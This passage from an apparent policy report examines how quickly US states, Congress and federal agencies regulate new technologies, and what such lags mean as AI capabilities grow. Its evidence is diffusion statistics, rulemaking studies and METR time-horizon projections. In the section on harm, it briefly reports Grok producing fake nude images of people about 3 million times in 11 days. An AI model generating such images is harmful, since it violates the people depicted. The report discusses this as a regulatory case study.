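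1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

If Congress and each of the 50 state legislatures had the same 5% chance of acting in any given year, Congress would take 20 years on average (1/0.05), while the first state would usually act within a year. States would appear to move faster even though every legislature was equally slow.

The median state does not get this advantage. After n years, the expected share of states that have acted is 1 − 0.95^n, which passes one half in the fourteenth year. Congress's chance of having acted passes one half in the same year. The median state is therefore a much fairer comparison with Congress than the first state is. In this model, the last state takes almost ninety years to act, on average.

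The 5% figure is fairly realistic. DellaVigna and Kim's *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2025) covers 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. In a typical year, a state that had not yet adopted a policy had a 3% chance of doing so in the early decades and a 5% chance in the most recent one. These estimates include only policies that at least one state had already adopted and at least five eventually did, so the chance for a new idea is probably lower. Giving Congress the same chance as a state is an assumption. If Quorum's figures are a guide, Congress's chance is lower, and part of the states' lead is real.

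Comparing Washington with the first foreign government to act also favours the foreign side, because any of nearly 200 countries could be first. China is a single government, so its lead in three of the six cases is stronger evidence of speed than the lead of whichever state happened to be first.

The number of governments at each level does not fully explain which level acts first, though. The country has thousands of cities, yet the first state acted before the first city on both ride-hailing and facial recognition. Cities were often slow or lacked the power to regulate.

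### When states copy one another

The calculation assumes that states decide independently, which they don't. Some share the same problems and preferences, so they tend to act or hold back together. If the fifty states behaved like ten independent groups, the first law would take longer to appear:

| Independent groups of states | Chance that some state acts within a year | Average wait for the first state |
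|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 1.1 years |
| 25 | 72% | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 years |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 5% | 20 years |

Even ten groups would give the states a large head start over Congress. The advantage disappears only if all the states move as one.

Copying other states' laws can't speed up the first state to act, but it can greatly speed up the median state. One way to see this is to calculate what share of the states without a law at the start of each year passed one that year. The figures below come from Rosebrook's counts for ride-hailing and Public Citizen's for election deepfakes.

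| Law and year | States without a law | Passed one that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, 2014 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Ride-hailing, 2015 | 48 | 26 | 54% |
| Ride-hailing, 2016 | 22 | 14 | 64% |
| Ride-hailing, 2017 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Election deepfakes, 2019 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Election deepfakes, 2020–2022 | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| Election deepfakes, 2023 | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| Election deepfakes, 2024 | 45 | 16 | 36% |

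Ride-hailing and deepfake laws each started with two states in the first year. The share of states adopting a law each year then rose to more than ten times its starting level for ride-hailing but fell to zero for deepfakes. The speed of the first state is therefore a very poor guide to how soon the median state will follow.

The rise doesn't prove that states were copying one another. In 2015, lobbyists for the ride-hailing companies and insurers were offering the same compromise in many states simultaneously, and in 2023 cheap image generators became a problem everywhere at once. DellaVigna and Kim make the same point about their own data. Neighbouring states may adopt the same law because one learned from the other, or because the same lobbyist visited both.

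### What predicts which states follow

DellaVigna and Kim measured which similarities between states best predict the spread of a policy. For each state without the policy, they checked whether the third of other states most like it in some respect, such as location, had adopted it more often than chance would predict. They scored this from −1 to +1. If 16 states have a law, chance would put about five of them among a state's 15 nearest, so five gives a score of about zero and ten gives a score of almost 1. They then estimated how much a high score raised the chance of adoption.

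From the 1950s to the 1990s, location was the best predictor. Since 2000, party control has been the best predictor among states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. Its coefficient for the 2010s was 0.64, compared with 0.42 for location. The effect of party control remained after the study accounted for how similar voters' policy views were. States that moved from divided to single-party government also became more likely to pass that party's laws, which did not happen in earlier decades.

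The study also found that policies have spread faster since 2000, but the median state does not adopt them any sooner. More policies now reach 11 to 20 states by the tenth year after their introduction, and fewer stop below ten, but the share that reaches more than 20 has not changed. Laws tend to spread quickly through the states that one party controls and then stall.

Technology laws have only partly followed this pattern so far. Party control did not predict when states regulated ride-hailing, and Republican and Democratic states have passed deepfake laws in similar numbers. Laws on the most powerful AI models look more partisan, since all three states that have them had Democratic governors when the laws passed. But the Illinois bill had nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans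 to reintroduce a bill in the coming session that would require safety protocols and incident reports.

Only three states have adopted these laws, so it is too early to tell how they will spread. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) took 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted. For each policy, they reran the same statistical model, adding a year of adoptions each time, as if researchers had studied the policy at successive dates. The estimated influence of neighbouring states changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted a policy. Statistical significance sometimes appeared or disappeared even later.

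How widely a state policy appears to have spread depends on when a study ends. New Hampshire started the first state lottery in 1964, and only 27 states had one by 1986, when a well-known early study ended. By 2013, 44 states did. Election deepfake laws looked like a failed idea at the end of 2022, when only two states had passed one in three years, but more than 30 states have now done so. The three laws on powerful AI models could likewise be followed by many more, or by very few.

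Mallinson's *Building a Better Speed Trap* (2016) measures a policy's speed directly, as a continuous quantity, while earlier studies mostly sorted policies into fast and slow. He found that federal incentives make policies spread faster and, in preliminary results, that belonging to a cluster of related policies does too. His replication study, *Policy Diffusion Speed* (2022), found that complicated policies gain less speed from public attention overall, but the effect varied a great deal between the datasets he combined.

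A federal incentive can make states act quickly. From January 1966, Washington offered to pay at least half the cost of Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. DellaVigna and Kim report that 26 states enacted the programme within a year, which is about as fast as the median state has ever moved.

### State laws that led to federal ones

State laws can also lead Congress to act. In the early 1960s, smog over Los Angeles led California to set the country's first limits on car emissions. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, car makers first opposed the limits and then argued that California was a special case. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits, the companies called for a national standard instead. Congress authorised federal emissions rules in 1965. In 1967 it barred states from setting their own, except for California,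 which could apply for a waiver.

California acted a few years before Congress, and Congress acted partly because of California. The threat of several different state laws, rather than California's alone, persuaded the industry to accept federal rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that federal regulation is most likely when companies fear the growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. Occasionally one state is enough to bring about federal rules, as Vermont was with its food labels.

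Regulation of electricity moved from one level of government to the next more slowly. Power stations began supplying American homes in the 1880s. Direct current could travel only a few miles, so cities did most of the regulation. Alternating current then carried power much farther, and states began to take over in 1907. Courts later ruled that states could not regulate the sale of electricity across state lines, which left those sales without a regulator. The Federal Power Act of 1935 then gave a federal commission control over interstate transmission and wholesale prices, and left retail sales to the states (Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*).

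Washington regulated electric power about fifty years after the technology appeared and 28 years after the first states did. A federal rule would have been of little use in 1890, when no power line was long enough to cross much of a state. Each higher level of government took over as the market outgrew the jurisdiction of the level below. This pattern would explain why ride-hailing stayed with the states, since car trips are local. It also suggests an earlier federal role for chatbots, which reach every state on the day they are released.

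Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, concludes that Congress should preempt state laws gradually, in narrow areas where it has already decided how to regulate. He thinks the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of the development of the most powerful AI models. States have taken on that job mainly because Congress has not.

States do not always act first. In 1958, Congress created the agency that became the FAA after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, which had been flying under separate rules. Congress did not need state laws to prompt it, and no state could have solved the problem.

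The AI industry now resembles the car makers of the mid-1960s. Schruers wants a single standard for all fifty states, and state legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). But state laws on the most powerful models conflict less than the industry's complaints might suggest. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois all concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can comply with all three states' laws by following the strictest requirement on each point, so the pressure on Congress is weaker than it was with cars. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass more than a modest measure on AI's electricity costs before the midterm elections.

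### Whether being first is worth anything

From July 2019, Virginians could press charges over fake nude pictures, almost six years before the federal law. An early law like this benefits the people it protects, whether Virginia's legislature is unusually quick or simply happened to be the first of fifty.

States that act first are also supposed to help others. In 1932, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory, trying an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Fiefia made the same comparison at the December panel and said Congress could learn from what the states had tried.

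Governments can learn from a state's law only if they wait for the results, and in these cases they mostly didn't. Twenty-six states passed ride-hailing laws in the year after Colorado's, before there was much evidence about traffic or accidents. Illinois passed its AI law in May 2026, when California's had been in force for less than five months and New York's had not started. Illinois legislators could borrow the wording and add an audit, but they could not know whether the original worked. DellaVigna and Kim found that party politics matters more than it used to in the spread of both effective and ineffective policies, which suggests that states do not simply copy what works.

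Colorado's legislature replaced the state's AI act before it took effect. Other states learned from it how much opposition a broad law would meet, and their legislators have since turned to narrower bills. Whether the act's rules would have reduced discrimination is still unknown, because finding out would require a state to leave a law in force long enough for someone to study it.

Early laws can also do lasting damage. Bullock shares Dickinson's worry that hurried rules are hard to undo, and Illinois took 16 years to fix the damages provision in its biometric law. The Cato Institute adds a harm that is harder to see: rules can stop companies from ever building some products. It recommends that states try pilot programmes and temporary exemptions before writing broad laws. In 2024 Utah did some of this by combining light disclosure duties with a scheme that gives AI companies limited relief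 from regulation while the state studies their products.

The main value of having fifty legislatures may be that some can act when Congress does not. Fiefia objects to the proposed Frontier AI Act partly because it would preempt state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". If Congress and each state had a 5% chance of passing a rule each year, Congress would have a 14% chance of passing a further rule during those three years, while at least one of fifty independent states would almost certainly have acted. The real gap is smaller, because states do not act independently and a federal bill might include useful rules. But a ban on state laws would also remove the kind of state pressure that led Congress to regulate car emissions, so Congress's chance of acting could fall below 5%.

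## What makes a government quick or slow

A government's speed depends partly on the kind of rule it is making. The table gives one example of each main route and the number of months until the rule took effect.

| Route | Example | Counted from | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | Utah's AI disclosure law | Publication of the bill | 3 |
| Act of Congress | GENIUS Act on stablecoins | Introduction of the bill | 23 (due) |
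| Federal rule with public comment | Part 107 on small drones | Congress's order to write it | 54 |
| Emergency federal rule | Registration of hobby drones | Government's announcement | 2 |
| Ruling under existing powers | Limits on automated calls with AI voices | The fake Biden calls | Less than 1 |

### Statutes

In every state except Nebraska, which has a single chamber, a bill goes through committee and a vote in one chamber, then in the other. Both chambers must agree on one text before the governor signs or vetoes it. A bill dies if it is still pending when the legislature's term ends. After the governor signs a bill, there is a wait before it takes effect, which was 49 days for Utah's AI law.

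Congress works in much the same way, but most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. After a bill becomes law, agencies often have to write detailed rules. The GENIUS Act, for example, takes effect 549 days after it was signed.

The wording of a statute affects how soon an agency starts. Haeder and Yackee, writing in The Regulatory Review, compared laws that gave the Interior Department new power to make rules. The median time to a first draft was just over a year when Congress required a rule and many years when Congress only permitted one. Congress also required the FAA to write Part 107, but the FAA took longer than the Interior Department's median for required rules.

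### Federal rules with public comment

A US federal agency first decides whether it needs a rule, gathers evidence and gets its managers' approval. It then drafts a proposal and analyses the costs. For significant rules, the White House budget office reviews the draft, which can take up to 90 days. The agency publishes the proposal, takes comments for 30 to 60 days, revises the text and sends it back for a second review of up to 90 days. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) sets out these limits. A final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a major rule.

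If both reviews use their full time, these steps add up to eight to ten months, but rules usually take much longer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 rules at four agencies and found that they took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final rule. The quickest, an SEC rule on online forums for shareholders, took eight months. The slowest, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on drug labels for doctors, took almost fourteen years.

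More than 60% of the rulemaking time in GAO's sample passed before the agencies published a proposal. Most of the delay comes from research, drafting and waiting behind other priorities, while comment periods and White House reviews explain a small part. GAO also found that a rule's size or complexity did not explain most of the variation in how long rules took.

Other evidence suggests that White House review is not the main cause of delay. A review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. A 1992 study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules found almost no link between review and the total time a rule took, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work. Individual rules can still get stuck there, as the drone rule Part 108 did.

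Workplace safety rules are among the slowest. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers 58 standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finished between 1981 and 2010. They took 15 months to 19 years, and 93 months on average. Officials and outside experts blamed added procedures, changing priorities and the strict standard that courts apply to OSHA's evidence. The average leaves out unfinished standards, such as one on silica dust that OSHA had been working on since 1997.

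Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and those took about 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the rest. But Congress had also excused OSHA from steps such as public comment for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines do not explain the whole difference.

### Whether rulemaking has slowed down

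Many legal scholars believe that federal rulemaking has "ossified" since the mid-1970s, as courts, presidents and Congress have added requirements. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against the rules that the Interior Department proposed for public comment from 1950 to 1990. The department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them before 1976, and about 40% afterwards.

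They still judged the evidence for ossification to be fairly weak. In the later period the department finished 90% of its rules within about two years, and fewer than 1% in the whole dataset took five years or more. It also proposed over 50% more rules a year than before. The extra months may also have had some benefit. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun to answer public comments properly.

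The main weakness of Yackee and Yackee's study is that it counts time from the proposal. As they acknowledge, their figures would therefore miss any growth in the earlier preparation, which took up most of the time in GAO's sample. They also left out proposals that the department abandoned, but these made up about 12% in both periods, so the omission probably did not distort the comparison much.

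Newer figures differ for similar reasons. Public Citizen found that rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years from their first listing in the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four at the EPA, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months, but its sample includes some rules that agencies issued almost at once. Public Citizen wants more regulation and the Cato Institute wants less, and each group's figure suits its position. Both found that the time varies greatly by agency. In the Cato Institute's sample, the agency that runs Medicare took just over a year for a typical rule, while the four OSHA rules took a decade on average.

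Even two years can be too long for a fast-moving technology. Dickinson argues that a rule written for one form of digital deception may be useless or harmful by the time it takes effect.

### Emergency rules and guidance

An agency can skip the proposal and comments if it has "good cause", for example because a delay would endanger the public. The FAA used this exception to register hobby drones. Agencies don't often use it for major rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of them without first publishing a proposal, and 55 of those responded to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic years they issued between two and ten such rules a year.

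OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but it issued none between 1983 and 2012 because it found the evidence required by law too hard to assemble quickly.

Guidance, such as FinCEN's on bitcoin exchanges, needs no comment period at all, but it can only explain or apply duties that already exist.

### Trading halts in five weeks

The SEC approved new trading halts on 10 June 2010, 35 days after the flash crash. American exchanges already had a rule that stopped all trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 10%. On 6 May the index fell by 9.16% at its worst, so the rule was not triggered.

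The new rules required exchanges to stop trading an individual share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The rules began as a pilot, due to run until 10 December, and covered mainly the shares of large companies. In a 2010 law article quoted in *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, Serritella pointed out that investors might still be able to trade a fund that held a share while trading in the share itself had stopped.

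The SEC could move fast because it already supervised the exchanges, which had submitted the rules themselves, and it used an accelerated procedure to approve them. The change was also small and temporary.

### Food labels in four weeks, or eight years

In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. It took effect on 1 July 2016, and President Obama signed an act overriding it on 29 July. The override came only four weeks after the law took effect, but the food industry and its allies had known about the law for more than two years.

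Vermont was the only state with such a law in force, but food companies worried about others. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states passed similar ones, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. Most experts also thought modified food was no riskier than other food, which made Vermont's rule easier to attack.

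Congress took four weeks to replace Vermont's labeling law with a much weaker national standard. The federal labels became compulsory only in January 2022, five and a half years later and almost eight years after Vermont passed its law.

### Four possible causes

Governments sometimes act after a visible incident, as they did with the trading halts and mine safety. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners in 1968, and Congress passed a mine safety act the next year. Yackee and Yackee found that the Bureau of Mines, which had usually proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11 in 1970 and 21 in 1971. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, however, still has not led to a federal statute on customers' money.

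Regulators may have acted faster on stock exchanges in 2010 than on crypto exchanges because the SEC already had power over stock exchanges, while no agency clearly had the same power over crypto exchanges. Existing power also helped California's utilities commission write its ride-hailing rules quickly. But it doesn't guarantee speed, since the FAA finished Part 107 late despite having full authority over commercial drones and an order from Congress.

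An industry that wants a law can speed things up a lot, though its support seems to work best when the other side gets something too. Ride-hailing companies brought legislators ready-made bills, and food companies wanted Vermont's law gone. Large technology companies wanted the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it, partly because it offered no federal rules in their place. Food manufacturers similarly asked Congress to override state nutrition labels in the late 1980s. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that the first Bush administration was sceptical until legislators drafted tough federal rules and let the states enforce them.

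Rosebrook's idea of functional fit explains why states regulated ride-hailing insurance, but it explains their handling of police technology much less well. Six states required warrants for police drone surveillance in 2013, but none did for facial recognition until 2023, although states were equally suited to regulating both. Few police forces had drones in 2013, so the early laws took little away from them. Many were already using facial recognition when legislators tried to restrict it.

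### Whether regulators understand the technology

Expertise might also affect speed. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study from George Washington University, compares how American regulators built up expertise on gene therapies and on connected and automated vehicles. Gene therapies fitted the FDA's existing process, in which a company must get clearance before it tries a new treatment on patients. Automated vehicles did not fit existing regulation, because American law treats the driver and the vehicle separately, and a driverless car is both. A federal agency sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and their police enforce the traffic laws.

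Regulators in both fields used several methods to keep up. In two of these, which the study calls "convening" and "seeding", an agency uses its own resources to help outside organisations absorb and use new knowledge, an advantage a company would normally try to keep for itself. The study covers only two fields and does not measure whether the better-informed regulators acted sooner.

Mine safety officials told GAO that what their inspectors learn from visiting every mine at least twice a year helps them write standards. OSHA covers nearly every industry and has to arrange time-consuming site visits to learn about a hazard.

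Where officials worked before may matter as well. Huchen Liu's *Rulemakers' Professional Experience and Rulemaking Efficiency in U.S. Federal Agencies* (2024) matched the careers of federal rule-writers to rulemakings between 1999 and 2023. It predicted that officials with no experience outside the federal government would finish a little over 70% of the rules they proposed, compared with 80–90% for those with the most outside experience. Time spent inside government was not linked to a similar difference. Agencies may give easier rules to people with outside experience, and Liu does not claim that the experience itself caused the higher completion rate.

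### What six famous cases can't prove

All six cases are technologies that alarmed people, so almost all of them had a visible incident, and there is no technology that caused little alarm to compare them with. The causes also overlap. In 2010 the SEC had an incident, existing power, willing exchanges and a familiar job all at once, so its speed can't show which of them mattered. Four causes, each present or absent, make 16 combinations, far more than six cases can cover.

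Any response is also easy to explain once its speed is known. A fairer test would list technologies and score them on the four causes before anyone looked up the dates of the laws. Even that might not settle much, since Rosebrook had 49 state laws on a single technology, and no cause she tested held up when the statistical method changed.

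## Planning for AI with these response times

Planners can roughly estimate how much AI will change during a 37-month lag before a rule takes effect by using measurements from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each one. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that human time, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

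Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

### How much AI changes during a lag

At that rate, the horizon grows during a lag of L months by a factor of

2^(L / 3.6)

Twelve months contain 3.3 doublings, or about a 10-fold rise, and 24 months contain 6.7, or about a 100-fold rise. If the limit is 27 hours today, it would be about 2,700 hours in two years, which is more than a year of one person's full-time work.

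METR earlier estimated a doubling about every seven months for 2019 to 2025 (METR (2026)). The table applies both rates to lags from the earlier cases to show what lags of the same length would mean from now on. It does not show what happened while those governments were acting.

| Lag in months | Case with that lag | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
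| 2 | Registration of hobby drones, from announcement | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 12 | – | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 17 | Utah's AI disclosure law | 26-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 24 | – | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 37 | California's SB 53 | 1,240-fold | 39-fold |
| 49 | Colorado's AI law | 12,500-fold | 128-fold |

Forecasts based on the two rates differ by a factor of three after a year and by almost 100 after 49 months, because an error in the doubling time compounds. At 49 months, the faster rate implies that models could do tasks that would take one person about 170 years. Nobody has tested a model on such a task, so the number has little meaning.

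An error in the starting level matters less than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low, which is about four months of growth however long the lag. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a 10% error would still turn the 100-fold rise over two years into anything from 67-fold to 170-fold.

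The trend could also accelerate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The forecasters now expect that during 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

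Other evidence suggests that the benchmark overstates progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google reported from inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of growth at METR's current rate. Naam also found that the gap was widening, which would mean that METR's results overstate the growth rate as well as the level.

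For planning, then, the conversion is useful up to about two years, and only as a range.

### Why task length doesn't measure harm

Lewis points out in *General capability* (2026) that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal units. A model that completes tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as able. Epoch AI, a research group, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train models. METR's newer tests included work that requires judgment. Models had to design tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

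Harm is even less closely tied to task length. Grok took only seconds to undress someone in a photograph, and it did so about 3 million times in 11 days. The damage came from the number of users and the missing safeguards. A model that can write software for a month without help might do no damage, or a great deal if its user wants to break into a bank. Planners can treat a 10-fold rise in task length as a warning that a rule may no longer fit the technology when it takes effect, but not as a sign that ten times as many people will get hurt.

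### Which lag to use

| Purpose | Lag to use | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Early experiment | First state | 17 months from release for AI, 18 for deepfakes, 77 for cryptocurrency |
| National coverage | Median state or Congress | 54–65 months for ride-hailing, 88 for intimate deepfakes, neither yet for the most powerful AI models |
| Protection of the people affected | Effective date | Colorado passed its AI act after 17 months, but duties start after 49 |
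| Emergency | President or agency with existing powers | Days or weeks from the alarm |

The first state's lag is the figure to use for estimating when researchers can first study a rule in practice. It would badly mislead a national charity that wants to know when its clients will have protection, because most of them live in other states and the law may not have taken effect yet.

An executive order isn't necessarily fast. President Biden's order on AI came 11 months after ChatGPT's release. An agency using its existing powers is quicker, but the protection may not last long. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, and both were back in 19 days.

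### From a new capability to a legal duty

Suppose that in January 2027 a company releases an AI agent that can break into a small firm's computers for a user with no expertise. Breaking in is already a crime, so prosecutors could charge those users from the first day. The lag here is the time until a law requires the developer to test for this ability, block misuse and report break-ins.

Each column below follows one real case, because adding up the slowest stages of different cases would give a total time that no government took. The low estimate comes from Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, after the Grok scandal. The middle estimate comes from California's SB 53, the first law on the most powerful models, and the high estimate from the platform duties in the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act.

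| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to alarm | 0 months | 4 months | −1 month |
| Alarm to signed law | 4 months | 30 months | 89 months |
| Signed law to duties in force | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Total | 7 months | 37 months | 100 months |
| Duties begin | August 2027 | February 2030 | May 2035 |
| Growth in task length, 3.6-month doubling | 3.8-fold | 1,240-fold | Too distant to estimate |
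| Growth in task length, 7-month doubling | 2-fold | 39-fold | Too distant to estimate |

The low estimate depends on luck like Minnesota's, where legislators already had a bill from the previous session and the scandal broke just before they returned. If the alarm over the hacking agent came in the summer of 2027, Texas legislators would normally have to wait until January 2029. The duties would also apply in only one state, though a developer might follow them everywhere.

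The middle estimate is the most useful for planning because it is based on California's law, which puts duties on AI developers and took 37 months, including a veto and a second attempt. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, since New York and Illinois will need 49 months. The high estimate reflects what happens when Congress spends most of the period without a bill that can pass.

By February 2030 the best models could handle tasks that would take one person either six months or 17 years, depending on the doubling time. A requirement to test for the abilities of the 2027 agent would be nearly useless by then. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing laws broadly, as Illinois did when it included faces in its biometric law.

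### Powers granted in advance

If deciding takes 30 of the 37 months, the obvious way to save time is to decide before the alarm. A legislature can give an agency a power now and state the conditions for using it. Britain did something close to this in 2025, when it passed a law making it an offence to create sexual deepfakes. After the Grok scandal, ministers only had to bring the offence into force.

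The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would apply the idea to AI. Its duties would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo 2026) notes that regulators could adjust the threshold by rule. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, so this trigger doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt. But the threshold doesn't measure what a model can do. If developers learn to build the hacking agent with less computing, the agency has to change the threshold, and federal rules often take years.

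Triggers can also fail to activate. The rule for halting all share trading did not apply in the 2010 flash crash because prices fell slightly too little. Connecticut's and Maine's food-labelling laws depended on other states joining, and had still not taken effect when Congress overrode Vermont's. Several triggers are safer than one, and for AI they might include computing power, a test result and a serious incident.

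Legal power alone is not enough either, as the FAA's late drone rules show. Officials would have to be able to judge a model within days to use Washington's proposed power over unsafe models, which Stan describes. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, has questioned whether existing agencies have the necessary expertise (Keith).

### Guidance and voluntary standards

Guidance is the fastest way to tell companies how an old law applies to them. Soon after the hacking agent's release, an agency could announce that it considers careless release an unfair business practice, much as the FTC argued that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition was unfair. But guidance can't give an old law a new purpose, which is why FinCEN's guidance didn't protect customers' coins. Dickinson, who prefers old law to new statutes, warns that guidance and informal enforcement make agencies less open and less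 accountable.

Voluntary standards can cover subjects that no law mentions, and legislators can later make them compulsory. But they have to be written first, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association says lawmakers should first define what an AI audit measures, and suggests using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Utah legislators worry that companies would choose and pay their own auditors. Settling what an audit measures and who chooses and pays the auditor before an alarm would shorten the lag, and neither needs a new statute.

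### A cap on how fast AI can scale

The proposals so far would make governments respond faster. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), by two MIT economists, instead studies how a regulator should slow a technology down when nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous.

In their model, a firm chooses in each period how far to develop or deploy its technology. This level can rise or stay the same but never fall, because the technology is irreversible. The technology is either good, so society gains more as the level rises, or bad, so society loses more. People learn which it is from raising the level (learning by doing) and from the passage of time (learning by waiting).

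The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but has different interests. Its payoff is an increasing convex function of society's payoff. For example, it might keep all the gains but bear only half the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants, so she looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

The answer is a cap that changes over time. In each period the charge on the firm is

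0 if the level is at or below the cap, and infinite if it is above

The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself with the information she has, and raises it as she learns. The proof begins with a firm that knows no more than the regulator. With such a firm, she can't do better than running the technology herself, so no policy can guarantee more. The harder step is to show that other firms never make things worse. A firm may go slower than the cap so that it can still stop if bad news arrives. Because the firm cares less about harm than society does, society also benefits when it holds back.

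Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this cap is the only such policy that the regulator will never want to abandon later. In an extension, a bad technology can become good as people find ways to limit its harm, but limiting the harm is harder at higher levels of the technology. Slowing down then also leaves more time for new laws and institutions, so the argument applies directly to response lags.

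The FAA's small-drone rule resembles such a cap. It let businesses fly drones low and within sight, and the agency was supposed to widen the limits as it learned. Ten years later, the FAA still hadn't finished the general rule for longer flights. The model assumes that the regulator updates the cap as soon as she learns something, but real agencies take years. It also assumes that no firm can break the cap or avoid it by moving to another country.

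The result that a regulator won't abandon the cap holds only if the regulator's aims stay the same. In the AI cases, policies mostly collapsed because the people in charge changed or backed down. The assumption that releases are irreversible is also only partly right. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded. The case for the cap is therefore strongest for models whose developers plan to release them for download.

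### Waiting on purpose

The value of learning before an irreversible step is easy to show with invented numbers. A technology has a 70% chance of being good, bringing a benefit of 1 each year, and a 30% chance of doing harm of 2 each year. It will be in use for two years, and nobody can withdraw it. Releasing it now is worth, on average,

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2

If society learns during a year of waiting whether the technology is good or bad, it can release it only if it is good and benefit from it for one year. That is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, much more than releasing it immediately. If society learns nothing, releasing the technology after the wait is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, less than releasing it immediately.

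Dickinson makes a similar argument about laws. He thinks legislators can't know enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it, and tend to legislate before the questions have settled. Large companies, he argues, then shape the rules meant to restrain them. He concludes that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general".

The two arguments conflict, because society should hold back technology while it learns if technology is hard to undo, but legislators should hold back if laws are. Many laws in these cases were easy to undo. Colorado replaced its AI act before it took effect, Virginia replaced its facial recognition ban within a year, and judges blocked several election deepfake laws. But Illinois kept a badly drafted damages provision for 16 years, which supports Dickinson, as do the ride-hailing laws that companies helped write. The record is mixed and doesn't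 support a general rule of waiting.

Waiting also works only if someone uses the time. California's moratorium on facial recognition in body cameras lasted three years and ended without a permanent rule. The most useful early laws may therefore be those that help governments collect information. California requires developers to report serious AI incidents within 15 days, which is a small burden on developers and gives legislators information to learn from while they wait.

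### The dispute over a three-year bar

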